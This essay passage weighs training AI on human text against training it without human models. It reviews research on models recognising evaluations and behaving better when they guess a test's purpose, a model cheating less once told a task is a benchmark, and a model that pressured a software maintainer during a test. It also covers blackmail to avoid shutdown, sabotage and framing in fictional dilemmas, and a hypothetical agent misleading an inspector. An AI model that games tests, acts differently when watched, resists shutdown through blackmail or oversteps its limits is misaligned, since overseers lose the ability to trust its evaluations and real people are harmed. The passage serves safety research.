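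The result does suggest that limiting the speed and length of a model's replies would be an easier protection than changing its training data. This could remove much of the model's advantage over experts, but the model would still be as persuasive as an expert and could talk to millions of people at once.

### Guessing what a test is for

Testers increasingly have to deal with models that think about the tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

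A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that Anthropic bases on models' internal activity. In 43% of audits, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse.

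A system can recognise a test without knowing anything about people. Suppose that half of a system's tasks are tests, and that a password file is in plain view in 40% of the tests but only 2% of the real tasks. A system that sees the file can be 95% sure that it is in a test. It could learn these frequencies from experience, without knowing that somebody put the file there or why. An agent trained in generated worlds might learn to tell one kind of world from another in the same way.

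Knowing what a tester wants to see seems to affect a model's behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model what the evaluation measured made a significant difference to its performance, while telling it that it was being evaluated did not. A false description of what was measured shifted performance in the opposite direction from a true one.

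All six models behaved worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, an agent might assume that the test measured persistence and push past a warning that it would have respected in ordinary work. These models understood people well enough to speculate about the testers but not well enough to guess correctly. A model that understood its testers better might pass more often without being any safer in real use, which is the problem Kumar and Garrabrant described.

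A small experiment with a newer model may show the beginning of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. A tester who announced the purpose would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five. peralice calls these results very tentative. The added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen found.

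A system without a model of humans could not infer a tester's purpose from general knowledge of testers, though it could still learn from its rewards which behaviour scores well. Its ignorance might make its test results easier to trust, but nobody has compared such a system with a text-trained one.

Other harms draw on knowledge of both software and people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a July 2026 test by the UK institute, including putting pressure on the maintainer of a real software project. Attacking software mainly requires knowledge of software, but pressure on a maintainer works only if the system has some idea of what will persuade that person. Removing human models might therefore have prevented part of this behaviour while leaving the system capable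 of attacking software.

### Teaching a model why

Knowledge of people also gives developers a way to improve a model's behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one kind of dilemma, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (Hubinger, who had proposed STEM AI six years earlier, is one of the authors.)

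The researchers first trained the model on conversations in which an AI faced similar temptations and resisted them, but this helped surprisingly little. The results improved a great deal when the AI in the examples also explained its values. The most efficient training data showed an AI giving careful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma, with no temptation for the AI itself.

| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
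|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About zero |

Although the advice was the least similar to the dilemmas, it also improved behaviour more than the other data did on a separate set of audits. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, which lowered the quality of the advice, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

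In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not mention blackmail. The improvement in behaviour from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think human text also caused much of the bad behaviour. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation with tools and a dramatic plot, the model relied on what it had learned from human text about how AIs behave. They suspect that much of this came from science fiction. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Their explanation fits the finding by Tice and colleagues that a model's behaviour improves if developers filter stories about AI out of its training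 data, and improves more if they add stories in which AIs behave well.

A system without human concepts could not learn from such material. Three million tokens would fill about 25 novels, which is very little text for learning what a promise is, why a person might feel betrayed, and what all the words mean. Claude already knew these things, so the advice only had to connect them with how an AI should act.

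The saving can be stated in terms of description length. Let L(V) be the number of bits in the shortest description of the behaviour that developers want, and C the human concepts that they would use to describe it. Then, apart from a small constant,

L(V) ≤ L(C) + L(V|C)

L(V|C) is the length of the description for a reader who already has the concepts. Training on a human corpus covers L(C), the larger part, and a relatively small amount of ethical advice can then supply much of L(V|C). Developers who train a system in a generated world would have to supply C as well, which would give the system the model of humans they had tried to avoid.

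Rules that describe the behaviour without those concepts can miss cases. XLand's agents received goals of this kind, such as keeping a sphere out of another player's sight. If a developer forbids an agent to hide a particular object from an inspector, the agent might leave the object in view and place a more interesting one in front of it. "Do not mislead the inspector" covers both cases, and many that nobody has thought of, but only if the system has the concept of misleading someone. The shared concept probably also explains how advice about a user's copyright dispute could affect what a model does with an engineer's private emails.

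A system without human models would not need all of this training. It could not blackmail an engineer without some idea of what she wanted to hide, and it would have no science fiction to draw on. It could still sabotage research or exploit a flaw in its instructions, so developers would have to prevent that with automatic checks, strict limits on what the system can do, or other safeguards.

The benefit of training with human concepts may also be smaller than these results suggest. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on similar dilemmas lowered the scores on them without improving behaviour on separate audits. Lindsey, writing for a research team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.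 In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in high-stakes experiments.

Anthropic had been using methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its production models for some time before the July test, so they were evidently not enough to keep Mythos 5 from attacking. They may still have helped, but there is no version of Mythos 5 without them to compare. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It had the relevant human concept but did not act on it. The investigators could discover this contradiction only because they could question the model in words and understand its answer.
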